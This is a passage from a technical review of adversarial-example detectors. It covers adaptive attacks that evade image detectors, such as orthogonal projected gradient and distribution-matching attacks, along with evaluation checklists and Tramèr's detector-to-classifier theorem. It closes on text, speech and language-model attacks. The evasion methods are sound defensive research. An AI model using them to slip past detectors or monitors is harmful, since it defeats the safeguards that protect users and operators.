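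- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that processes a transformed version of the image, and expects the two to disagree on adversarial images.
- The SPAM detector borrows from methods for finding messages hidden in images, and looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong class and passed the detector, with perturbations limited to 0.01 in L∞ norm. Each false positive rate corresponds to a detector threshold.

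| Detector | Success in the original paper | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 50% false positives | Selective, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% | 51% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37% | 83% | 16% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 91% | 77% | 49% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | not tested | 54% | not tested |

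At the more usual limit of 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors when they were set to a 5% false positive rate. Even if they had rejected half of all clean images, the detectors would have missed 62% to 98% of the attacks.

The same honeypot detector had an AUC of 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method, which shows how misleading an oblivious test can be. The SPAM result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original detector's final stage with a small neural network, so they broke the pixel features rather than the exact published system.

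The results on Dense Layer Analysis show that testing with only one of the new attacks can make a detector look stronger than it is. At the limit of 0.01, the orthogonal version gets past the detector 37% of the time, while the simpler selective version does so 83% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, but later papers, including *A Few Large Shifts* and the paper on BEYOND, have adopted it as a standard test.

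### Moving images towards the clean distribution

The orthogonal attack needs the detector's gradients, so each new detector requires a new attack. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, instead attack the assumption that most detectors share, that adversarial images have unusual representations. Their attack alters 250 images together and minimises

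γ · Σ_ℓ MMD_ℓ(G, X′) + Σⱼ L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ)

X′ is the set of altered images, and G is a set of natural images that the classifier assigns to the target classes. The first term is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, summed over all layers ℓ of the classifier, and the second pushes each altered image into its target class. Neither term depends on a particular detector.

The sum over layers was necessary. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, an attack on the layer before the logits reduced the detection rate of SAMMD, a batch test that uses this layer, to 1% for batches of 100 images. Tests on most earlier layers still detected between 80% and 100% of the batches. An older method, which copies the representation of a single natural image, can evade detectors that test one image at a time. But the copies as a group lack the spread of natural images, and tests at most layers detected over 60%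 of the batches.

With all layers in the loss and a pixel limit of 0.03, 97% of the images reached their target class, and tests at each layer detected at most 3% of batches of 100. These tests flag up to 5% of clean batches, so they were doing no better than chance. The weight γ sets the balance between the two goals:

| γ | Images that reach the target class | Batches of 300 that SAMMD detects |
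|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The images aren't perfectly natural. SAMMD detected the attack 78% of the time when given 2,000 of them, half to tune its kernel and half for the test, but few defenders will collect that many images from one attacker.

Kaya and colleagues then ran the attack, without adjusting it, against four detectors that judge single images. The table gives the false positive rate a defender would have to accept to catch 95% of attacks. Random guessing would have a false positive rate of 95% at that detection rate.

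| Detector | PGD | Kaya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender, a Gaussian mixture for each class | 34% | 92% |
| Noise test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA, nearest neighbours at several layers | 83% | 90% |

JTLA's performance could not drop much here because it was already poor against PGD, though JTLA did well against a different standard attack. The noise test remained partly effective, but it fails completely against an attack designed for it. A generic attack is therefore a useful minimum test, but a detector that withstands one may still fail against a more specific attack.

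### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that test against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including some detectors, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its developers had reported. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field, but they reported the results for every defence they selected.

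Almost all thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In a typical case, Roth and colleagues attacked their noise test with PGD averaged over the noise, the standard remedy for randomness, but kept PGD's objective. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the logits of an ordinary image from another class, much as Hosseini and colleagues had done independently. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged 17% of the images, compared with the 71% Roth and colleagues had claimed. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise flagged only 10%, because each of the ten checks had to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate the same. Once the attack also averaged the copied logits over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

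Other papers stopped searching for adversarial examples too early. The tests of k-Winners-Take-All used 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point and relied on attacks transferred from another network to rule out masked gradients. Complicated defences posed a different problem because an attack on every component at once is hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues usually did better by finding the one or two components that mattered and attacking only those. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

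### What the attacker has to know

The attacks on the thirteen defences and the four detectors assume full access to the model and the defence, but an attacker often needs less. Kaya and colleagues' attack uses the classifier's weights and a supply of natural images but no knowledge of the detector, and copying logits requires only the same. Keeping the detector secret therefore offers little protection if the classifier is public.

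An attacker without access to the classifier can make adversarial images on a substitute network. Kaya and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and ran batch tests at every layer of the target network. The detection rates are for the layer that performed best.

| Substitute and target | Images that fool the target | Batches of 50 detected | Batches of 100 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to another ResNet-50 | 46% | 19% | 84% |
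| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 24% | 21% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 to MobileNet | 41% | 41% | 94% |
| VGG-16 to MobileNet | 46% | 60% | 99% |

When the attacker had access to the target, the same attack succeeded on at least 94% of images, and the best layer detected at most 7% of batches of 100. Keeping the classifier secret therefore helps the defender a good deal. Even without that access, the attack is harder to detect than PGD, which the best layer detected at least 99% of the time with only 50 images. The defender also has to know which layer to use, because the average layer detected between 20% and 58% of the batches of 100.

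These weak results also make transfer a poor way to test a defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim that a defence stops half of all attacks.

An attacker who can't see the model may still be able to query it. Decision-based attacks use only the final label, and Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks can match gradient attacks if run long enough. If the system tells users when it rejects an image, an attacker can use the rejection just as they would use a label.

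### Tests a detector should pass

The failures above suggest a set of checks to make before believing that a detector withstands adaptive attacks:

- **No limit on the change.** If the attacker may change the image freely, a photograph of a cat can become an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the detector has to accept. An attack that fails even then has a faulty search. One of the thirteen papers reported attacks that couldn't fully defeat its classifier on MNIST with a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.
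- **More effort.** Extra steps and new starting points shouldn't change the result. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated runs often reduce accuracy by 10% or more.
- **Attacks without gradients.** If these do better than a gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.
- **A range of confidence levels.** C&W tends to stop unusually close to the decision boundary and PGD tends to produce unusual confidence, so the test should include images between the two, with the confidence of ordinary clean images.
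- **Imitation of clean images.** The attacker should try to match the logits of natural images and their representations at every layer.
- **Details of the failures.** For attacks that failed, the paper should report both the classifier's loss and the detector's score. A reader can then see whether the images met one condition by a wide margin and missed the other.
- **An attack by someone else.** This requires the developers to release the code and the trained detector.

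A detector can pass all of these checks and still be weak, because each one catches only a particular mistake. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that each defence needs an attack designed for it. Another check, which Tramèr applied to published detectors, is to work out how robust a classifier the detector's claim would imply.

### How recent papers test their detectors

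Many detection papers from 2025 and 2026 still test their detectors on fixed attacks. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* tested its sliding-mask detector on ten attacks, none adapted to the mask. Zhang and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on the fast gradient sign method, BIM, C&W and DeepFool. *FeatureLens* (2025), which classifies images by 51 measurements of frequency, edges and texture, tested its detector on the fast gradient sign method, PGD and C&W.

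Some papers make the test harder by training on one attack and testing on another. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text. It also tests on new datasets and sets its threshold for a false positive rate of 2%, stricter than most. Such tests show whether a detector works only on the attack it was trained on, but not how it performs against an attacker who adapts to it, because every attack is still designed to fool only the classifier.

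*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector that makes ten altered copies of an image and measures how often the label changes, how similar the representations stay and how high the output entropy is. A final classifier uses these measurements to recognise clean images and five kinds of attack. The paper assumes an attacker with complete access to the target model, which could be mistaken for an adaptive attacker, but all its attacks target the image classifier and none is designed to evade the detector. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUC was 0.94 for PGD, 0.88 for rotations and similar distortions, and 0.865 for "zero-day" attacks, which combine PGD with rotation or scaling and are new to the detector.

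An adaptive attack on AEGIS would probably begin by averaging the loss over the altered copies, as attackers have done with noise and dropout. This would make the label more stable and the entropy lower, changing two of the quantities the detector measures. Boughdiri and colleagues themselves write that adaptive attacks defeat confidence-based detectors by keeping the confidence high.

Other recent papers do include attacks on the detector. MeetSafe was tested against several, though some of them searched poorly for adversarial examples, and *A Few Large Shifts* used the orthogonal attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a detector-aware attack as well as unseen attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, ends its evaluation with attacks on both the classifier and the detector.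 The detectors' developers designed or chose all these attacks, as did the developers of most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

The adaptive test of USAD, the batch test by Zhou and colleagues, illustrates why the details matter. Their attack uses PGD to maximise

Σᵢ L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) − g(X′)

Here L is the classifier's loss for the correct label and g is the detector's statistic for the whole batch. The objective has no weight to balance the two terms. In the earlier worked example, the part of USAD's statistic that compares spreads was 0.2. The cross-entropy loss of a single image passes 10 when the correct class's probability drops below about 0.00005, and it has no upper limit. If the full statistic is similarly small, the attack gains far more by increasing the classifier's loss than by evading the detector. Kaya and colleagues avoided this by using a loss that approaches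 zero once the image reaches its target class, and by trying weights up to 128.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD with an attack strategy from the 2021 paper that introduced SAMMD. That paper also reported that SAMMD withstood the attack, but Kaya and colleagues later reduced SAMMD's detection rate to about its false positive rate. USAD may be stronger than SAMMD, but its adaptive test is weak evidence of that.

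### When a harder attack is worth something

A detector that an expert can evade may still be useful, because many attackers will run standard software without studying the target, and detectors catch a large share of standard attacks. This advantage can shrink quickly, since Bryniarski and colleagues have published the code for their attack. Extra computation alone will rarely stop an attacker. The published code needs a few minutes on one graphics processor to attack a CIFAR-10 detector and a few hours for ImageNet. Kaya and colleagues needed 10 minutes to make 1,000 images, compared with 1.5 minutes for PGD.

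Limits on what the attacker can try matter more. The attacker in the earlier example, with ten attempts and a 10% chance each time, succeeds about 65% of the time. Blocking the account after three rejected images reduces this to 27%. An attacker who has to work from a substitute model is also at a disadvantage, as the transfer results show. Neither limit helps if attackers can download the whole system and test attacks on their own copy.

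Detectors also force attackers to make larger changes, which is useful where people look at the images or something else limits the change. The effect is clearest when the classifier is robust too. Against an adversarially trained network, Kaya and colleagues' attack reached its target on only 42% of images at the usual limit of 0.03, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Raising the limit to 0.07, about 18 steps of the 256-level pixel scale, increased the attack's success rate to 82% and SAMMD's detection rate to 46%. Tramèr and colleagues expect that copying logits would probably fail against such a network, because earlier work found it hard to make a robust classifier give one image the logits of another. They leave open whether the noise test would work there or whether a better attack exists.

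Another option is to train the detector on attacks against itself. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this, then runs the orthogonal attack and treats its high loss as evidence that the attack failed. But a poor search also ends with a high loss, and the paper prints the orthogonal formula with its two gradients swapped. If the code follows the printed formula, the attack never made orthogonal steps. Hosseini and colleagues' detector failed against a new attack even after 25 rounds of such training. Tramèr and colleagues warn more generally that if the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, the trained model won't resist a stronger one.

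## Must an adversarial example look unusual to the model?

Most of the detectors described so far depend on some version of the same argument:

1. Adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold.
2. The model's outputs or representations preserve the distance from the manifold.
3. The detector's score ranks inputs by that distance.
4. An attacker can't lower the score without visibly changing the image.

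Some evidence supports each step, but each also faces a serious objection. If any step fails, an adversarial example can look ordinary to the model.

### Do attacks leave the data manifold?

The best evidence that adversarial examples look unusual to the model comes from a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them at random. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched over these transformations for the natural image closest to each adversarial one. The closest was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest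 neighbours.

However, almost any small change to an image moves it off the manifold at nearly a right angle. Suppose the manifold has 10 dimensions and the images have 784 pixels. A change in a random direction has on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of its squared length along the manifold. Harmless camera noise therefore also moves an image off the manifold, and can move it about as far as an attack does. Rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 256 levels moves it by an L2 distance of about 0.06, compared with 0.169 for the C&W attack.

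Some differences between adversarial and natural images are artifacts of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. On MNIST, adversarial images differed clearly from natural ones in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in MNIST digits but slightly positive after an attack. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

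Attacks can also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained networks that generate an image of a given class from 10 numbers, then searched for changes to those numbers that made a classifier mislabel the image. The search found changes a person might make, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the image more. Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalization errors, meaning natural inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

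### Errors on a sphere

On some data, a model can have errors that lie on the data manifold and close to nearly every natural input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, projecting the result back onto the sphere after every step. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

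Every point on the inner sphere is equally likely under the data distribution, so no measure of how natural the input is could single out these errors. They are close to most points because of the geometry. For any model that misclassifies a share μ of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is at most 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises the limit to 0.21.

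The limit is so low because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends to a height of 0.10, so its edge is close to the equator and to most other points.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, there is "no hope" of finding a characteristic that shows an error was caused by tampering. Almost every error is a small step from a correctly classified point, so the errors an attacker finds are no different from those the model makes by chance. A detector might still recognise errors in general, for example by the model's low confidence.

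The spheres are a poor guide to real images in one respect, because the geometry of MNIST doesn't force a network's errors to be as close to the images as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the MNIST images but was on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary network got 0.7% of images wrong, and its errors were only 1.3 away. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors even on the spheres, with or without an attack.

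### Perturbations that contain real features

An adversarial change may also add patterns that really do indicate the wrong class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

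useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.1 and the attacker can shift f by 0.5 on any image. The second average is then −0.4, so the feature helps on clean images but misleads the model under attack. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish these non-robust features from robust ones, because both improve accuracy.

To test whether adversarial changes contain useful features, they proceeded as follows:

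1. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class t.
2. They relabelled the image as t. To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong.
3. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network was 63.3% accurate when t was chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, t depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would classify real dogs as cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in natural images of class t.

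On this account, a cat photograph altered so that the network classifies it as a dog contains real evidence for "dog", and its representation may resemble that of an ordinary dog photograph. The image is still odd in that it combines a cat's shape with fine patterns typical of dogs. But a detector that looks for this mismatch has to recognise the cat reliably while under attack, a problem that robust classifiers have not solved.

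Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not all adversarial examples work like this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Separately trained networks should disagree more about these than about examples built from shared features, which would help detectors based on disagreement. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, attacks on the original network most often fooled the kinds of network that learned most from the relabelled images.

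Researchers also dispute how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. But even if these features are less useful for other tasks, the attacked classifier still uses them, so a detector that reads its activations faces the same difficulty.

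### What the network preserves

The best argument for looking inside the network is that it amplifies adversarial changes. Changing each pixel value by less than one step of the pixel scale can move the image's internal representation from one class's region to another's, and kernel density caught many attacks that overshot the wrong class's training images. But an attack works by moving the representation towards the wrong class. If the representation stops among those of that class's training images, its distance from them is small, however far the image is from the data manifold in pixel space.

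A representation with fewer entries than the input can't preserve every distance. The MNIST network described at the start has 784 inputs and 200 entries in its last hidden layer, so around any image there are at least 584 independent directions in which a very small change to the pixels leaves the representation practically the same. A detector that reads only that layer can't measure how far an image has moved in those directions.

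Outputs preserve even less. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of random noise and changed them until a network assigned them to a chosen class with a confidence above 0.9. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images occupied, using the participation ratio

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th principal component. Equal variances in three directions and none elsewhere give 3, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, the ratio was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class, it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Most of these images still looked like noise to a person.

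The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the starting points, since random noise varies equally in all directions and the search barely had to change it. But the short search is also evidence against using confidence as a sign of distance from the manifold, because noise is about as far from a natural photograph as an image can be. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the ratio fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust. High confidence is therefore a better, though still weak, sign of a natural image in a robust network.

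### Ranking images by suspicion

Even a score that rises under every attack can be a poor detector, because scores also vary among clean images. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and an attack raises each image's score by one standard deviation. Every adversarial image then scores higher than its original, but the AUC is only 0.76. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 9% of the attacks.

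Scores also respond to things other than distance from the manifold. Entropy, for example, also rises when a digit is ambiguous. A density score is less affected because it is defined to fall with distance from the training data, but it uses only the chosen class's training data, as represented in one layer.

### The price of looking ordinary

A detector could still be useful if looking ordinary to the model forced the attacker to make visible changes. Stutz and colleagues' results offer some support, since attacks that stayed on the manifold usually changed the image more. Carlini and Wagner examined a simple defence based on the same idea, which gives the classifier only the first few principal components of an MNIST digit, so changes in other directions have no effect. With 25 components, attackers needed nearly three times as much distortion as with all 784. But the defended network was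 fully connected, and it was still easier to fool than almost any unprotected convolutional network, the usual type for images. Restricting a convolutional network in a similar way did not make it harder to fool.

All ten detectors in that study failed on CIFAR-10 against changes too small for a person to see. The step is more plausible for classifiers that are already robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on attacked images that had fooled its best model, with changes limited to 8/255. It estimates that human accuracy under such attacks also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels. In those cases the attack changed what the image shows, which an adversarial change is not supposed to do.

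Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that "there are no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". This described what researchers knew at the time and was based on ten detectors and two small datasets. Distance from the data manifold is the best candidate for such a property, and newer theories still give it a central role. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites several, including one in which ordinary training bends the decision boundary into shallow dimples around the data, so that a short step off the manifold crosses it. But harmless noise also moves images off the manifold, and some adversarial examples stay on it. The theories explain why misclassified inputs lie close to ordinary ones, but they don't identify a property that defenders could detect and attackers couldn't remove.

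By definition, the model mislabels every adversarial example. A detector that withstands all attacks has to recognise each of these errors, which is close to knowing the right label.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem, described at the start, makes this connection exact. It turns a detector robust up to ε into a classifier robust up to ε/2 by searching within ε/2 of a rejected image for one the detector accepts.

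The triangle inequality shows why the label of the accepted image is right. Let x be the clean image, x̂ the attacked version, at most ε/2 away, x′ the image that the search finds, and d the distance between two images. Then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ lies within ε of x, where the detector accepts only images that the system labels correctly. The search always finds such an image, because x itself is in range.

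In an example with ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. The attacker raises one value from 100 to 104, and the detector rejects the resulting image. The classifier then searches the images within 4 steps of the attacked one for an image that the detector accepts. In all of these images, that pixel value is between 100 and 108, at most 8 steps from the original. The same limit holds for every other value, so any image accepted in the search is within 8/255 of the clean photograph, and its label must be "cat".

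A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr published the theorem in 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The construction resembles error correction, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse construction also works. It starts with a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If this system accepts an altered image at distance ε from a clean one, all images within ε/2 of the altered image share its label, including the image halfway between the two. The halfway image is also within ε/2 of the clean one, where the classifier is always right, so the shared label is correct. If the classifier is robust on 74% of images at 8/255, the new system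 is robust on at least 74% at 16/255, but it may wrongly reject up to 26% of clean images.

### Published claims and the current record

To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr subtracted each detector's false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a lower limit on the robust accuracy implied by the results in each detector's paper, assuming they hold for every attack, though most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. The table gives the results for some of the detectors discussed above.

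| Detector | Dataset | Limit on the change | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
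| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Papers that test adaptive attacks can also report implausible results. A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had low error rates on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an L2 limit of 8.9. That limit is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could have replaced a 3 with a real 8. The reported attack must have failed to find such replacements.

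Classifiers have improved since 2021, but not enough to make the largest claims plausible. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%. The best model from the 2024 scaling study achieved this after training on 300 million extra synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The runner-up initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

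The Mahalanobis result would imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, well above the record at the smaller limit of 8/255. A detector tested at 8/255 should be compared with a classifier at 4/255, but the leaderboard figure is for 8/255. At 4/255, the record holder must score between 73.71%, its robust accuracy at 8/255, and 93.68%, its accuracy on clean images. Linear interpolation gives about 84%. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore probably still imply a new record, though by a smaller margin than in 2021.

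A plausible number is not evidence that a detector works. The noise test's 66% was plausible because it was below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the test's detection rate to zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. Even if it searches only whole steps of the pixel scale, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values within 4/255, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier is equally robust. Researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification is possible but computationally hard, and the theorem doesn't rule out efficient detection in those problems.

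Tramèr doubts that this helps with photographs. Nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it unlimited time for each image, and the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new ones. The construction in the proof needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so it would be robust despite that shortage. This argument rests on experience and could be wrong.

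For many detectors, the search may also be easier than the number of images suggests. An adaptive attacker already has to look for a nearby image that the detector accepts, and gradient descent often finds one. Developers who believe their detector is robust could run the same search as a defence and measure the resulting classifier's accuracy. If gradient descent fails to find an accepted image even when one is known to be nearby, then the failure of an adaptive attack on that detector is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

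Results for certified defences fit the theorem closely. These defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a given limit succeeds on a particular image. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the classifier reached 33% (at 8/255) and the detector 32% (at 16/255). Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less for certified defences, because certification would be easier with unlimited computation, which would allow checking every image within the limit.

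The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who don't search for the detector's weaknesses, so a high detection rate against these oblivious attacks doesn't imply a breakthrough in classification. The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches, which replace one small area of an image, don't meet this requirement. Changing a 5-by-5 square in one corner and then another in the opposite corner takes two permitted steps, but the result isn't a change to any single area of twice the size. Detecting patches might therefore be much easier than classifying patched images correctly.

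## Text, speech and language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from classifiers that assign a single label to each image. A speech recogniser or a language model produces a new probability distribution at every step, so a detector has to combine a series of entropies or representations into one score. Text also differs from images because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

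### Entropy in speech recognition

*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) tested output entropy on a recogniser for spoken digits. At each time step, the recogniser's network gives probabilities for 95 speech states, and a decoder then finds the most likely sequence of digits. The score was the highest entropy across all time steps.

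An average would hide a brief anomaly. If 99 of 100 steps have an entropy of 0.1 nats and one has 2.0, the average is 0.12 but the maximum is 2.0. However, a cough or a slammed door could also produce one uncertain step and raise the maximum.

They fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings and flagged any score improbable under it. Fitting the detector therefore requires no adversarial examples, and it can flag unusually low entropy as well as high. The attack used PGD to make the recogniser output a random sequence of one to five digits. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings, the AUC of entropy was between 0.978 and 0.990 for four kinds of network, and between 0.991 and 0.998 when the perturbation was smaller. At the larger perturbation, mutual information did as well as entropy for an ensemble of five networks (0.993), but was no better than guessing for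 a network with dropout (0.498).

Smith and Gal found nearly the reverse for photographs, where iterative attacks lowered the entropy, and mutual information was the better score. A likely reason is that an attack on an image has to change only one prediction, while an attack on speech has to impose a wrong state at step after step, and a single uncertain step raises the maximum entropy. Many of the attacks also succeeded only partly, with the recogniser's accuracy on the attacker's text at just 40% to 70% for three of the four networks, which may have left recordings halfway between two transcriptions. Incomplete attacks can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attack worked much better on the ordinary network and the AUC there was still 0.989. None of the attacks was designed to keep the entropy near its clean value.

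### Why words make the search harder

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a film review usually replaces a few words with near-synonyms. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) explains that the gradient attacks used on images don't work directly on text because they need a continuous input. The gradient may point from "worst" towards "tough", but no word lies a small step in that direction, so the attacker has to try whole replacements and run the model on each.

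Text is hard for an attacker to adjust because it can't be changed in small steps. An image attacker can usually find a slight change that helps to fool the classifier without affecting the detector's score, but replacing a word abruptly changes both the classifier's output and the detector's score. The number of possible inputs is not the obstacle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, though this is far fewer than the 10²⁹³¹ images within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

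Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that existing attacks on language models require five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. The attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations. Attacks on text classifiers require less computation but are still slow. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reports that attacking 5,000 film reviews took up to 44 hours, or about 32 seconds per review.

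However, often nobody reads the input to a language model before the model processes it, so an attacker's changes needn't be small or inconspicuous.

Adversarial text is hard to search for, which also makes defences harder to judge. When an adaptive attack fails, a poor search is even more likely to be the reason than it is with images. Jain and colleagues leave open whether simple defences really are stronger for language models or whether attackers only lack good optimisers.

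### Density estimation for text

Density scores carry over to text with little change, because a text classifier also turns its input into a vector before computing the logits. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* adapts Lee and colleagues' Gaussian model to the widely used text models BERT and RoBERTa. The method reduces the representation from 768 dimensions to 100 with kernel principal component analysis, which captures nonlinear as well as linear variation. It then fits a Gaussian to each class, using the minimum covariance determinant to exclude outlying training texts, and flags any text with a low density.

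The reduction matters because some directions in the original representation have variances as small as 10⁻¹², which is a standard deviation of one millionth. Along such a direction, a meaningless difference of 0.001 counts as 1,000 standard deviations and can dominate the score.

The method needs no adversarial examples, and it had the highest AUC on 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The table gives the share of attacks detected on BERT at a false positive rate of 10%. The TextFooler and PWWS attacks replace words. The median length is 161 words for the long reviews and 16 for the short ones.

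| Detector | Long reviews, TextFooler | Long reviews, PWWS | Short reviews, TextFooler | Short reviews, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the text is) | 49% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Word frequency | 85% | 88% | 61% | 80% |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 86% | 76% | 33% | 23% |
| Robust density estimation | 97% | 88% | 66% | 54% |

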